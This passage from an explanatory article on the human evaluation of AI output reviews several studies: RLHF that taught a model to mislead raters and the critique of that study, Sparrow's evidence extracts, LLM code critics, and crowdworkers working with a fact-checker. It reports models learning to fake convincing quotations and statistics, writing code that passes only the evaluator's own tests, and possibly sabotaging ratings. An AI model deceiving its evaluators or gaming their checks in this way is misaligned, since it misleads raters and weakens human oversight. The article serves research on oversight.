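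Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more believable. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one pair of faulty programs, the trained model's version passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's version passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

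In another experiment, the researchers rewarded only answers that were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

### Whether the training was realistic

Wen and colleagues presented their set-up as ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward models for passage questions never received the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The program also cut the passages to a few hundred tokens before the model in training read them. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

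Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and reasoning before each answer. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation, the other version of the passage task or the programming task. About a third of the programming problems were also missing text, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on that task.

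*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. This fairly describes many raters, since a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read. But the evaluators in the study had the passage and could search it for a quotation, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate.

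The human results still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to persuade a judge who can't check them. But they are a poor guide to how strong this effect is in ordinary training, where the model can often get more reward by being right. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators only whether an answer was correct, and suggest testing whether evaluators are harder to fool when they give more detailed feedback, such as marking errors.

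### The search extracts beside Sparrow's replies

DeepMind tried to make checking easier by showing Sparrow's raters an extract of about 500 characters from a web page beside each reply based on a search. Of the 220 replies that raters thought needed evidence and that included some, they found 78% both plausible and supported by the extract. Sparrow showed evidence in 84% of the cases that needed it, so about 66% of factual questions received a plausible answer with supporting evidence. Reranking accounted for part of the success, since the untrained agent reached 71% when it could choose among eight candidates. On a separate set of forum questions, where Sparrow always had to search and chose among four candidates, the figure was 54%.

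A supported statement can still be false. Suppose someone claims on a forum that antibiotics cure colds, and Sparrow repeats the claim and shows the post. The extract supports the reply, and a rater who doesn't know the claim is false may find it plausible. Sparrow's searches did not exclude forums, and Glaese and colleagues did not study whether its sources were trustworthy. A short extract can also omit a qualification that appears elsewhere on the page. Raters who are asked about support therefore judge whether the agent represented its source faithfully, which they can do in a minute, but not whether the source is right.

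To estimate accuracy, some of the researchers checked 200 conversations against outside sources. Raters had asked Sparrow factual questions in half the conversations, and the untrained agent without web search in the other half. The researchers judged about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. They judged 63% of its answers completely true, compared with 44% of the untrained agent's. These figures exclude answers the researchers were unsure about. The raters had not been trying to trick the agent into making mistakes, and the researchers could often tell which agent they were checking because only Sparrow showed evidence.

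Raters called Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy after 69% of these conversations, compared with 54% for the untrained agent. Trust rose along with accuracy, but a single rating at the end of a conversation doesn't show whether raters trusted the true answers more than the false ones.

The researchers also made mistakes when judging conversations. In one conversation, a user asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend. One researcher objected that the agent had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it hadn't, and the first agreed. A third then noticed that Sparrow had called itself "clearly not a male", which left open whether it had a gender. Glaese and colleagues concluded that subtle cases need several rounds of discussion, and that a capable model could supply some of the objections.

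### Model-written critiques of code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to train models that point out problems in code. For code with naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred these critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. This is itself a preference rating, so a confident but mistaken critique might do well. However, the critics also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

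The critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless". Most of that data was not code, so the critics also worked on tasks they had not trained on. The result also shows that raters had missed errors in the data OpenAI was using, not just in laboratory tests.

The critics sometimes invented bugs, and a rater who believed them might penalise correct code. In this experiment, contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer invented ones.

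### Combining crowdworkers with a fact-checking model

Google DeepMind later studied which parts of a model's work a rater should see. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, used the most common verdict, and took the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the model's confidence.

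The model was tested on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users. Three raters with special training in fact-checking had judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The model matched that verdict on 87.7% of the sentences. Crowdworkers who did their own research matched it 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

But the model's confidence was a good guide to when it needed help. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the crowdworkers' majority. On the other 1,638, it was right about 92% of the time. Using the crowdworkers' verdicts for the 280 doubtful sentences and the model's for the rest gave

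$$\frac{1638\times0.924+280\times0.713}{1918}=0.893.$$

This 89.3% was higher than either the model or the crowdworkers achieved alone, and people had to judge only 15% of the sentences. The figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences.

### Evidence helps, but verdicts mislead

Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of crowdworkers different parts of the model's output. The table shows individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences.

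| What crowdworkers saw | Model was right | Model was wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with the model's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

*The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.*

The model's reasoning and verdicts helped people most when they were right. When they were wrong, they did the most harm, and people who saw a wrong verdict with its explanation did considerably worse than people who had no help. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation might always defer to the model. Quotations alone gave people the results of the model's research but left them to reach a conclusion, and improved accuracy without this harm.

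Crowdworkers over-relied on the model even though the interface repeatedly warned that it could be misleading. In another test, crowdworkers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right, but they still followed the model's mistakes. Showing two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts avoided over-reliance, but accuracy was 64.9%, no better than without assistance. The crowdworkers had twice as much to read, and the researchers suspect that some ignored it.

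When a larger group used the quotations and voted, the majority was correct on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. Combining these verdicts with those of the model raised accuracy on the full set from 89.3% to 91.3%. However, people who had taken part in the earlier experiments were allowed to do this task, so practice may explain some of the gain.

### Practice and expertise

A final round of experiments supports this explanation. By then, unassisted crowdworkers individually judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. Combining their majority verdicts with the model's gave 90.3% accuracy, a gain about half as large as the one the quotations had seemed to bring. The quotations no longer helped these more experienced people significantly, and showing them the model's verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than they were with no help.

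Developers therefore have to retest any form of assistance as the raters and the model improve. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker used a model that is now several generations old, so crowdworkers would probably improve on fewer of a current model's verdicts.

In Hosking and colleagues' study, expert raters found five times as many errors in the baseline replies as crowdworkers did. The DeepMind study can't measure how often its trained raters were wrong, because it judged everyone else against their verdicts. The DeepFact study of research reports found that specialists also make many mistakes when they have to find the evidence themselves.

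Jain and colleagues expect reliable reference verdicts to become harder to get as models improve. If a model and a panel of trained raters disagree about a sentence, a test like theirs counts the model as wrong, even when it has found something the panel missed. They think people will still be needed to judge what users want, since a person's own preference is the standard there, and to guard against models that might deliberately sabotage the ratings.
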